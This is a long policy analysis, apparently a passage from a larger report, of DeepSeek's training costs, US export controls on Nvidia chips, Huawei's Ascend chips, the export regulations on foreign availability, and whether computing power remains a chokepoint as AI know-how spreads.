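DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for training V3 is plausible. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. So V3 was efficient, but it still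 fit the usual relation between a model's size, its data and the computing it needs. Both estimates rely on DeepSeek's figure for the amount of training text, which outsiders can't verify.

The price is less realistic. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out that DeepSeek did not rent the chips and that this was not its only training run. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei put the cost of 50,000 chips of the same generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, buying 2,048 would cost $41 million, about seven times the headline figure of $5.6 million, though DeepSeek could keep using them afterwards. DeepSeek also stated that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and test runs. It improved V3 using an R1-series model, and the table does not list the cost of training that model.

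The $5.6 million should therefore be compared with the cost of another model's final training run. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Many people instead compared V3's cost with the billions that American companies spend in total.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

The United States restricted Nvidia's chips at different times, and DeepSeek reportedly owned several kinds.

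| Chip | Status for China in January 2025 | What DeepSeek reportedly had |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Restricted since October 2022 | 10,000, bought before the controls |
| H800 | Allowed at first, banned in October 2023 | 2,048 used for V3, perhaps more |
| H100 | Banned since its release | Some, probably smuggled |
| H20 | Allowed | Some |

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's H100s, H800s and H20s totaled 50,000. Amodei repeated this figure but cautioned that it might be wrong. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the export controls.

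Nvidia had designed the H800 to satisfy the October 2022 rules. It computed as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but took another eleven months to correct it. They argue that if it had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which are 6.7 times slower than H100s.

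On that figure, 2,048 H20s would have needed more than a year for the final run, while about 13,700 could have finished it in the same 57 days. A faster ban would therefore have made V3 slower or more expensive to build and raised the cost of every failed experiment, but a determined company might still have built it.

### The case that the controls backfired

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fell, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. On this view, scarcity pushes Chinese engineers towards methods that need fewer chips, while American companies have little reason to economise. Once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods. Brookings added that controlled chips were already sold on a black market and that Chinese companies could use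 chips in other countries remotely.

DeepSeek's paper gives this argument some support. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to eight experts, often on different machines. DeepSeek's chips had slow connections, and without special measures they would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing. The engineers arranged the work so that chips could compute while data was in transit, and they limited each token to four machines. They also did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which in theory is twice as fast as the usual 16-bit one.

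DeepSeek later removed the four-machine limit but kept the expert design, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains. Some of these methods would save money on any chip, so a company with unrestricted access to H100s might have wanted them too. It is hard to know how many of them DeepSeek adopted because chips were scarce.

Even if scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive, the controls would not necessarily have backfired. Suppose they cut a company's supply from 40,000 chips to 10,000, and the shortage leads its engineers to double their efficiency. The company can then do as much as it could have done with 20,000 chips and its old methods, which is half of what it could have done without the controls. The controls would backfire only if efficiency rose more than fourfold.

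The follower falls further behind if it publishes its methods, because an American company with 400,000 chips can adopt them and double its efficiency too. That company then has forty times the follower's computing power, instead of the ten times it would have had without the controls. DeepSeek published V3's methods in detail, so its American rivals were free to use them.

### The replies

Amodei's main reply was that V3's cost was unsurprising. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level fell by a factor of about four each year, and he thought V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models on the scaling curve. V3 should therefore cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. By this estimate, V3 was cheaper than expected only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million.

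Amodei runs a competitor and did not give Sonnet's exact cost, but GPT-4's cost provides a separate check. *LLMs4All* puts it at $50 million to $100 million for training. OpenAI released GPT-4 21 months before V3, and a fourfold yearly fall would bring that cost down to between $4.4 million and $8.8 million. V3's $5.6 million is within this range, though V3 may have been somewhat ahead of the trend because it was also the better model. RAND's figures imply the same fourfold yearly fall, with better algorithms halving the computing needed every eight months and hardware doubling in value for money every two years.

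Amodei also described V3 as close to American models "7-10 months older", counting from when Anthropic trained Sonnet. By release date, the original Sonnet was only six months older than V3. Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO*, a critical response to his essay, adds that it was a more recent version of Sonnet that beat V3 at coding. If so, Amodei combined the older version's age with the newer version's ability, which makes DeepSeek look further behind than it was.

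Another reply is that the controls were meant to limit China's total computing power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) made this argument and called V3 "a single data point". Amodei similarly did not think the controls were designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $100 billion.

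The foundation accepted the no-moat argument for existing models. It expected hundreds of open models as capable as those of 2024 to appear whatever governments did, and thought that licensing them would probably fail. But it claimed that chips would still determine who built the next generation. RAND made a related argument against the theory that scarcity breeds innovation. If scarcity reliably did so, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, and they don't.

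Both pieces also quoted Liang, who had told an interviewer that money had never been the problem for DeepSeek and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence that the controls made things harder for his company, but Liang could only guess how much more DeepSeek would have achieved without them.

### What each side should expect

In January 2025, most of the evidence was about the past work of one company, DeepSeek. But the two views lead to different predictions about what it would do next.

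| What to check | If chips are not a serious constraint | If the controls hold DeepSeek back | DeepSeek's record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | It can afford to train models as large as the leaders' | It can't | Liang reportedly said it can't |
| Source of chips | Chinese chips replace Nvidia's | It relies on stockpiled, rented or smuggled Nvidia chips | Both Huawei and Nvidia |
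| Service | Enough capacity for its users | Limits or higher prices at busy times | Low prices, with peak-hour surcharges planned |
| Next flagship | Arrives as fast as rivals' models | Arrives late | 15 months after R1 |

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. By then, OpenAI had gone from o1 to GPT-5.4. DeepSeek had kept improving V3, and in February it expanded how much text the model could handle at once. The long wait for V4 fits the view that chips were scarce, but other Chinese developers worked under the same controls and released models more often. Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 between April and the end of the summer. The controls therefore cannot fully explain the wait, and DeepSeek's decision to adapt V4 to Huawei's chips may have lengthened it.

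### The move to Huawei

DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 so that Huawei could tune its chips for the model, and withheld that access from American chipmakers, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) describes V4 as ready for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the smaller V4-Flash as running on more than eight kinds of chip. This is progress towards independence from Nvidia, at least for running finished models.

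Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used. According to Baptista, Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash. Huawei had good reason to advertise a larger role, so the stronger V4 Pro was probably trained mostly on other chips, most likely Nvidia's.

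In July, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described post-training V4 models on a large Huawei system. This goes beyond inference, but pre-training, which took up 96% of V3's chip-hours, is usually the more demanding test.

Critics can fairly point to V4 as a drawback of the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had worried that his company would lose its Chinese developers, and DeepSeek's work gives other Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about new orders within days. But it also notes that American controls were already limiting how many chips Huawei could make.

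CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says the controls need to prevent large-scale smuggling and stop Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from becoming a real alternative to Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. According to the paper, both are likely to be very difficult, and the controls can at best slow China down. By that standard, V4 was a setback for the controls but did not prove that they had failed.

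### Liang's meeting with investors

The most detailed evidence on DeepSeek's chips comes from investor meeting minutes that leaked in July 2026. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes when Zhang reported on them for the Chinese news service Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang was also speaking to people who might pay for more chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

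According to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. Liang thought his company was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and had obtained comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. He attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to the gap in computing power. His estimate of the lag is well above the eight months that CAISI measured for V4 Pro, perhaps because he was allowing for unreleased American models.

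The figure of 20,000 chips is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 reported in January 2025. Some of the 50,000 were H20s, which count for much less, but this may not explain the whole difference if most of the 20,000 were new. If the minutes are right, DeepSeek had far less computing power in early 2025 than Amodei assumed when he wrote that it was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. That would make V3 more impressive, as critics of the controls believed, and would also mean that DeepSeek was shorter of chips than defenders of the controls thought.

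DeepSeek was still buying from Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allotted it 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, and that Liang said his larger rivals needed these more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Other companies may have had the same option, since a Chinese report from June, listed in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), described large technology firms buying banned Nvidia B300s directly. Such purchases show that enforcement has gaps. They also suggest that Huawei's chips are not yet a full substitute for Nvidia's, since fewer companies would otherwise risk buying banned chips.

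The shortage matters most for the largest models. Liang said the biggest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions for the best Chinese ones. He estimated that training one would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, a Spanish report on the leak. DeepSeek's Huawei allotment was 8% of that Ascend total. But 20,000 H-series chips are almost ten times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, so in principle they could repeat the run in about six days. The controls could therefore hold back China's most ambitious projects while doing almost nothing to stop a company from building another V3.

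Money is part of the problem too. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in May, and Liang reportedly said that even this would not buy enough computing power for a model with 800 billion active parameters. Training such a model on as much text as V3 would cost only about $120 million by the accounting behind the $5.6 million figure. The two figures are consistent if the larger model needs much more text and DeepSeek must also buy the chips and pay for experiments. Liang's complaint illustrates how much the $5.6 million leaves out, and it weakens his earlier claim that money was never the problem.

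There is weaker evidence on whether DeepSeek had too few chips to serve its users. It charged less than a dollar per million tokens of output, which doesn't suggest a severe shortage. But OKdiario reports that it was preparing surcharges for peak hours, and a company with spare chips would have less need to move customers to quieter times. Any popular service might add such surcharges, however, even one with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

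### Did the gap widen?

Defenders of the controls also made predictions about China as a whole, which have so far been less accurate. The Foundation for American Innovation expected the American lead in hardware to become "clear and compounding" as Chinese stockpiles aged. Amodei wrote that several companies could build good reasoning models only because the method was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". But in mid-2026 Z.ai and Moonshot were releasing strong reasoning models within months of the leaders, and Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models had barely changed since the previous October.

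Defenders can answer that the US government did not keep the controls as tight as they had asked. It later allowed sales of the H20 and H200 to China, and chips it had banned continued to reach the country. This answer is reasonable, but if defenders attribute every Chinese success to a loophole and every Chinese failure to the controls, no evidence could count against the policy. A government deciding whether to keep the controls should judge them by how well they would work under the enforcement it is likely to provide.

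### What would China have built with free access?

The effect of the controls is the difference between what Chinese companies achieved and what they would have achieved without the controls. Suppose V4 Pro is eight months behind the leading American models, as CAISI found. If DeepSeek would have been two months behind with free access to chips, the controls added six months to the American lead. If it would have been eight months behind anyway, they had no effect on the lead. If plentiful chips would have made its engineers wasteful and left them ten months behind, the controls shortened the lead by two months. V4 Pro would be the same model in all three cases, so we can't determine which is true by testing it more carefully.

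A rough calculation shows what one would need to know. Take RAND's estimate that algorithms halve the required computing every eight months, and suppose that leader and follower both quadruple their computing power every year. The two trends together multiply what each company can do by about 11 a year. A follower with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power then reaches any given level after a lag of about

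3.4 × log₂ *k* months.

A developer with a twentieth of the leader's computing power would lag by about 15 months, in the middle of Liang's range. Measured lags are shorter, presumably in part because followers also copy and distil. If DeepSeek would have had a tenth of the leader's computing power without the controls, it would have lagged by about 11 months, so the controls added between three and four months. If it would have had a fifth, they added about seven.

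The formula also quantifies the backfire theory. If scarcity made DeepSeek twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and its rivals did not adopt its methods, the efficiency gain would offset having half as many chips. The controls would then have backfired only if unrestricted access to chips would have less than doubled DeepSeek's computing power.

The answer depends mainly on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. The Foundation for American Innovation imagined "tens of millions" of Nvidia's best chips crossing the border if the controls ended. That seems too high for the near term. The Chinese investment plan it cited was worth $139 billion, which would buy about 7 million chips at $20,000 each even if all of it went on chips. But a small fraction of that number would have been far more than DeepSeek had. If Liang is right that Chinese companies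 also lack capital, they would have bought fewer chips than American companies even in a free market, and the controls are responsible for only part of the gap.

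## What does export control law say about goods that foreigners can also supply?

American law says that export controls generally work less well on goods that foreigners can also supply and should be limited, but it does not forbid them. A formal procedure for lifting such controls still exists, though it probably does not cover AI chips. Huawei's chips would meet parts of the procedure's test when compared with Nvidia's H200, but they fall short on performance. When the United States opened the way to H200 sales to China in January 2026, it did not find that China could get an equivalent chip elsewhere.

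### From a prohibition to a warning

Export lawyers use the term "foreign availability" for the idea that refusing to sell something to buyers denies them little if they can get much the same thing from someone else. This resembles step 3 of the no-moat argument. The U.S. Congress wrote a version of this idea into law in 1977, and the *Export Administration Act of 1979* made it more elaborate.

Under the 1979 Act, the president was not to control goods or technology available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and of comparable quality. The Commerce Department had to keep checking for such foreign supply and could not require a licence while it lasted. The president could keep a control anyway if lifting it would harm national security, but the department then had to publish the reasons and an estimate of the economic cost.

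The 2018 Act that replaced it is weaker. Paragraph 6 of the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* says that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective at stopping buyers from getting them. It adds that such controls "should be limited" to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. A government that wants to control AI chips can easily name such an interest.

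A separate provision, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, requires the Commerce Secretary to set up a process for assessing whether a comparable foreign item is available in quantities that make a control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", but the provision doesn't specify the mechanism. The government could lift its own control or persuade the other supplier's government to impose one.

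### The four criteria

The detailed test for foreign availability is older than the 2018 Act. It is in Part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. A foreign item must meet all four of the test's criteria.

| Criterion | What it means for a buyer in China |
|---|---|
| Available in fact | China makes the item or can obtain it from a third country |
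| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to meet China's military needs, so American exports would add little to its military potential |
| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics that define the controlled item, and is alike in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the control's purpose |

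Any exporter can ask BIS for an assessment at any time, or within 90 days of being refused a licence. The department's technical advisory committees can also ask for one, and the Commerce Secretary can start one unprompted. An exporter should offer evidence on each criterion, such as foreign catalogues, sales receipts, eyewitness reports or a laboratory comparison of the US and foreign products.

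An exporter who successfully claims foreign availability after being refused a licence may make only the sale in question. A broader claim can remove the licence requirement for the item altogether, and BIS must then also remove it for similar items that are no more capable.

The president can override a finding for six months, and extend the override by up to twelve more. During that time, the United States must negotiate with the supplier's government to end the foreign supply. If the talks fail, BIS has to lift the control. Negotiating makes sense when a friendly country is selling machine tools to an adversary. But if the supplier is Huawei and the buyers are in China, American diplomats would have to ask Beijing to stop a Chinese company from selling chips to other Chinese companies.

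The procedure has also been slow. *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that assessments took 16 months on average, although the 1979 Act had envisioned 90 days. Unfinished cases had been open for up to 47 months. The Commerce Department struggled to get evidence and was reluctant to publish a finding that the Defense Department did not support.

### Does Part 768 still have force?

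Exporters can probably still claim foreign availability, but the process is of little use to a chip exporter. Part 768 was still in the regulations on 26 June 2026, and BIS continues to invite claims in its *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*. Both cite the 1979 Act as their authority, and Congress repealed almost all of that Act in 2018. But the 2018 Act kept existing export regulations in force until the government changed them, and it requires an assessment process of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* points out that the 2018 Act, unlike earlier export control laws, has no expiry date. The requirement will therefore not lapse by itself.

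Parts of the text are out of date. It lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO allies, as "controlled countries" alongside China and Russia. It also requires some decisions to go for review to COCOM, a Cold War export control body that dissolved in 1994.

A chip exporter's bigger problem is that Part 768 applies only to items "controlled for national security purposes". National security is one of several official reasons for control in the export regulations, and the licensing policy for advanced AI chips comes under a different one, "regional stability". BIS could therefore return a claim about the H200 without examining Huawei's chips.

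The exporter could answer that BIS justifies its chip rules by national security, whatever heading it lists them under, and that the 2018 Act requires a process for assessing the foreign availability of any controlled item. This is a reasonable reading. But even if a claim under Part 768 succeeded, the government could still refuse a licence on foreign policy grounds. The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency decisions, so an exporter who lost would have few ways to challenge the result.

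### The etching tools of 2015

The procedure has worked for the chip industry at least once. In July 2014 SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment makers, told BIS that Chinese customers could already buy Chinese-made plasma etching tools, which cut fine patterns into silicon. American companies needed a licence to sell theirs.

BIS opened an assessment in September 2014. Its officials visited a Chinese manufacturer of the tools and a Chinese chip factory that used one. In February 2015, BIS announced that the Chinese tools met all four criteria, according to the Federal Register (2015). BIS asked the State Department to propose that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, drop the tools from its list.

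In May, without waiting for the other countries to agree, BIS made the tools eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers, as it explained in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015).

The exporters won because the control had a fixed technical definition and a Chinese company had passed it. The finding did not establish that Chinese tools were as good as the best American ones. BIS restricted sales of advanced etching tools again in 2023 under new definitions, so the finding about one generation of machines did not exempt the next.

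### Substitutes in the chip rules

The rules on chips and chipmaking equipment have their own, simpler provision on foreign supply. Section 744.23 requires a licence for many items that would help China build supercomputers, advanced chips or the machines that make them. Under paragraph (d)(3)(ii), BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item "performs the same function" and doesn't need a licence under the section.

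An exporter can meet this condition more easily than the four criteria, because it does not have to show how many of the foreign items exist or how good they are. But the exporter also gets less by meeting it, since BIS only has to consider the application on its merits and can still refuse it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) introduced the policy, it described it more generously, as a presumption of approval.

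Companies also raised foreign availability in their comments on the October 2022 controls, with mixed results. BIS dropped the licence requirement for the most ordinary parts and materials going into Chinese chipmaking machines, recognising that they were "available from multiple sources". When a company objected that memory chips were on sale everywhere, BIS replied that its controls covered only factories making more advanced chips, with 128 layers or more. A third objection was that some equipment was already widely available in China and that controls on it would fail even if allies joined in. BIS replied only that it was working with other governments.

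BIS also explained that it controlled some parts to stop China from building its own chipmaking machines. Part 768 applies to foreign supply that already exists, whereas these controls are meant to keep a foreign supply from developing. If they work, exporters will have no comparable Chinese machine to cite.

Huawei's Ascend chips probably do not qualify as substitutes under section 744.23. In May 2025, BIS said in guidance that Huawei had probably broken American rules by using American software or chipmaking tools without permission to make its Ascend 910 chips. Anyone who used the chips could face penalties. On that view the chips need a licence, so they can't count as the licence-free foreign item that the section requires.

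BIS has a reason to exclude chips made in violation of American export controls, since a company could otherwise get a control relaxed by violating it. The exclusion still seems artificial, because an Ascend chip can do the same work in a Chinese data centre whether or not Huawei broke American law to make it.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just within the limits the United States set in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales to China. In July the administration reversed itself, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales there. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%.

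*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made the H200 decision law on 15 January 2026. BIS previously presumed it would refuse sales of such chips. Now it considers them case by case if the chip is below two limits and its maker was already selling it in the United States when the rule came out.

One limit is that a chip's total processing performance, or TPP, must be below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The other limit is that the chip must exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

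The exporter must also show that:

- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from chips meant for them;
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the chip's computing power as American customers have;
- the buyer is not a military or intelligence user and will keep such users from reaching the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample of each shipment in the United States.

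The second condition could become tighter over time. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers since launch, it can send up to 500,000 to China. Once American customers move on to newer chips, the total number of H200s shipped to them stops growing, and so does the number China can buy.

The rule does not cover H200s that a Chinese company wants for a data centre outside China, or H200s that would ship from a third country. BIS still presumes it will refuse those licences. It expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year.

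None of this is a finding of foreign availability. The requirement that a chip be "commercially available in the United States" concerns American customers, and Nvidia could meet it even if no foreign company made AI chips. BIS does not mention Huawei in its explanation of the rule. It says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect Americans' supply of chips.

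### Ascend against the H200

An assessment of Huawei's chips under Part 768 would therefore be hypothetical, but it would be more careful than the slogan that China can make its own chips.

Huawei's chips are available in fact, because Chinese companies use them and DeepSeek has adapted its models to them. They also seem to come from a non-US source, which Part 768 defines by the supplier's location, so Huawei qualifies even if it broke American rules. But BIS also considers how much a foreign product depends on American technology, and could count that dependence against a claim of foreign availability.

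Quality is harder to judge. The table uses the manufacturers' published figures.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the H200's TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 15% | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 51% | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 81% | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 100% | 4,800 |

The newer Ascend 950PR has a lower TPP than the 910C because Huawei designed it for calculations with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which count less toward TPP. Huawei's own figures for the 910C vary a little. A technical paper by its engineers implies a TPP of about 12,000.

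An exporter's best argument would follow the etching case. The main controls on AI chips start at a TPP of 4,800, and both Ascend chips are well above that. China can therefore get chips that meet the controls' definition, just as it could with etching tools in 2015.

But Part 768 also requires the chips to be alike in performance and in anything else relevant to the control's purpose, which here is to slow the training of advanced models. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek probably trained it mostly on Nvidia's. Training also requires thousands of chips to work together for months, and a specification sheet doesn't show how often they fail or how much extra engineering they need. BIS could reasonably conclude that the H200 is in a higher class than the Ascend chips.

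The case for decontrolling the H20 was much stronger. The Ascend 910C has more than five times the H20's TPP, though the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster, which matters a lot when a model is generating text. If BIS had found the 910C comparable to some controlled chips, it would have had good grounds to decontrol chips with the H20's computing power, but not the H200.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

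Estimates of Huawei's output conflict. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum. Some estimates count dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, and can look twice as large because each 910C contains two.

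By TPP, 600,000 Ascend 910Cs would equal about 485,000 H200s, and 200,000 would equal about 160,000. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Buyers sometimes order more than they need when they expect a shortage, but even half that number would have about twice the total TPP of Huawei's planned 910C output.

DeepSeek's reported purchases of banned Nvidia chips also suggest that Huawei's customers can't get all they need.

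Yet Huawei might still meet the quantity criterion in Part 768, which defines a sufficient quantity for China as one that meets the country's *military* needs. An army that wanted to run existing models to analyse satellite images might need only tens of thousands of chips, which Huawei can clearly supply. If the worry is that a commercial laboratory will train a frontier model and the army will then use it, the military need is close to that of the whole Chinese AI industry, and Huawei falls far short. Part 768 was written with weapons and radar in mind, which did not require a choice between these readings.

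### Would Huawei fill the gap?

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, both defended chip sales to China by arguing that Huawei would otherwise take the market. Their argument is partly about foreign availability and partly a prediction that, if Nvidia leaves, Huawei will earn the money Nvidia would have earned, improve its chips, and win over the developers who now write software for Nvidia's. Part 768 does not take this prediction into account, because it compares the goods that exist today.

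Whether American chip sales to China hurt Huawei depends on what limits Huawei's output. Suppose Huawei can make 600,000 chips a year and Chinese companies want a million of similar power. If Nvidia sells them 400,000, Huawei still sells all of its own, and China ends up with a million chips instead of 600,000. Nvidia takes sales from Huawei only if Huawei can make more chips than it can sell with Nvidia in the market. American controls on chipmaking equipment were still restricting Huawei's production in 2026, so the example with limited supply was closer to the truth.

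This weakens the argument for the near term, but less so for later years. Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's software may be slower to switch to Huawei's, even when Huawei has chips to spare. But Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling to China, and Huang was arguing for sales long before the H200 decision.

Beijing has further weakened the argument by discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips, first the H20 in 2025 and then the H200. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted its own industry. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to Chinese customers, although the United States had approved small amounts.

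If Beijing can protect Huawei's sales by restricting imports, American exports will do little to hold Huawei back. Beijing could let companies import H200s only for work that Huawei's chips can't do. The United States would then supply what China most lacks while taking almost no business from Huawei.

Part 768 accepts signs that a country is not trying to buy an item in the West as evidence that it has enough, so an exporter could try to cite Beijing's policy as evidence for the third criterion. But a government may refuse imports to build up its own industry even when its companies don't have enough of the item, and the black market in Nvidia chips suggests that this is happening in China.

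### Would a downloadable model qualify?

Part 768 applies to software and technology as well as physical goods, so its criteria could in principle cover model weights. The United States has had no general licence requirement for weights since it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. If it introduced one for national security reasons, an American developer could point to an open-weight Chinese model and ask for an assessment.

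A model made by a Chinese company and posted online would easily meet three of the criteria, because it is available in China, comes from a non-US source, and can be copied without limit. Quantity would be an issue only if BIS also considered the chips needed to run the model.

The dispute would be about quality, and its outcome would depend on the control's purpose. DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5.5 on CAISI's mathematics tests, so a control meant to keep mathematical ability from China would look futile. A control aimed at hard programming tasks or cyberattacks would be easier to defend, because the best American models were still well ahead in those areas. Such a comparison would probably have supported the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's two best models.

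The procedure is also too slow for AI. Suppose an American company is barred from exporting its model's weights, and a Chinese open model matches its performance after six months. Even if the company files a claim that day and BIS starts work at once, the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide, so the model could be ten months old before the company gets permission to export it. At the pace GAO found in the 1980s, it would be 22 months old. If the president overrode the finding for the full 18 months, the control could stay in place through several generations of models.

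The Diffusion Rule avoided this delay because it automatically exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, without requiring companies to file a claim. This exemption was also broader than one based on foreign availability, because the published model could be American.

China's proposed licences for exporting AI models would complicate the first criterion. BIS accepts a foreign country's export laws as evidence of whether its goods are available to other countries. If China blocked the export of a new model, the model would be available in China but not in Japan or the United Arab Emirates. An American developer could then have a stronger argument for selling to Chinese customers than to allies, the opposite of what the United States would want.

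The closest precedent is encryption software, which people could also copy and send abroad at almost no cost. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the list of military goods to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, he determined that exporting it could harm national security even if comparable foreign products existed. Part 768 still exempts those items from its mandatory reviews. The government relaxed most of the encryption controls in 2000, after years of complaints that American companies were losing sales to foreign ones, but exporters could not have forced the change by claiming foreign availability.

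## If know-how spreads, is computing power still a chokepoint?

Computing power is still a chokepoint for some purposes. Limits on it can slow a rival's largest projects and restrict how much it uses AI, even when ideas and weights spread freely. But they can't keep an existing capability scarce for long, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reproduce it.

### Why chips are different

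A developer can copy a model's weights to another country in hours, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. The original owner loses neither the weights nor the knowledge. A chip, however, can only be in one place, and only one company can train a model on it at a time. Few companies can design or manufacture the best chips, and a new factory takes years to build. So a government that expects know-how to spread may still hope to control the chips. Such a government accepts step 1 of the no-moat argument but denies step 3, that restrictions achieve little.

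A chip shortage also limits what a company can do with a finished model. In mid-2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that export controls had hurt Chinese developers most in their ability to serve users. A few days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that the model was very slow. Publishing the weights partly gets around this problem, because a foreign hosting company with plenty of Nvidia chips can then run the model for other users.

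### Who gains from better algorithms

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs do not necessarily erase a lead. They write a model's performance as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money a developer spends on computing, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Both kinds of progress have an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given performance, and a performance effect, which lets each developer get more from the same budget.

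Suppose it takes 100 units of computing power to train a model that can find flaws in software, and 1,000 units to train one that can break into a well-defended network. A large company with 300 units can train only the first model, and a small company with 30 units can train neither. If algorithms then become ten times as efficient, the two models take 10 and 100 units. The small company can now train the first model, but only the large company can train the second.

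The large company can lose its advantage if better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computing power adds almost nothing, and small developers have caught up. But the advantage grows if the leader raises its spending faster than others or keeps its best algorithms secret. Pilz and colleagues thought the leading companies were doing both in 2023. They noted that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

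### How quickly does a capability get cheaper?

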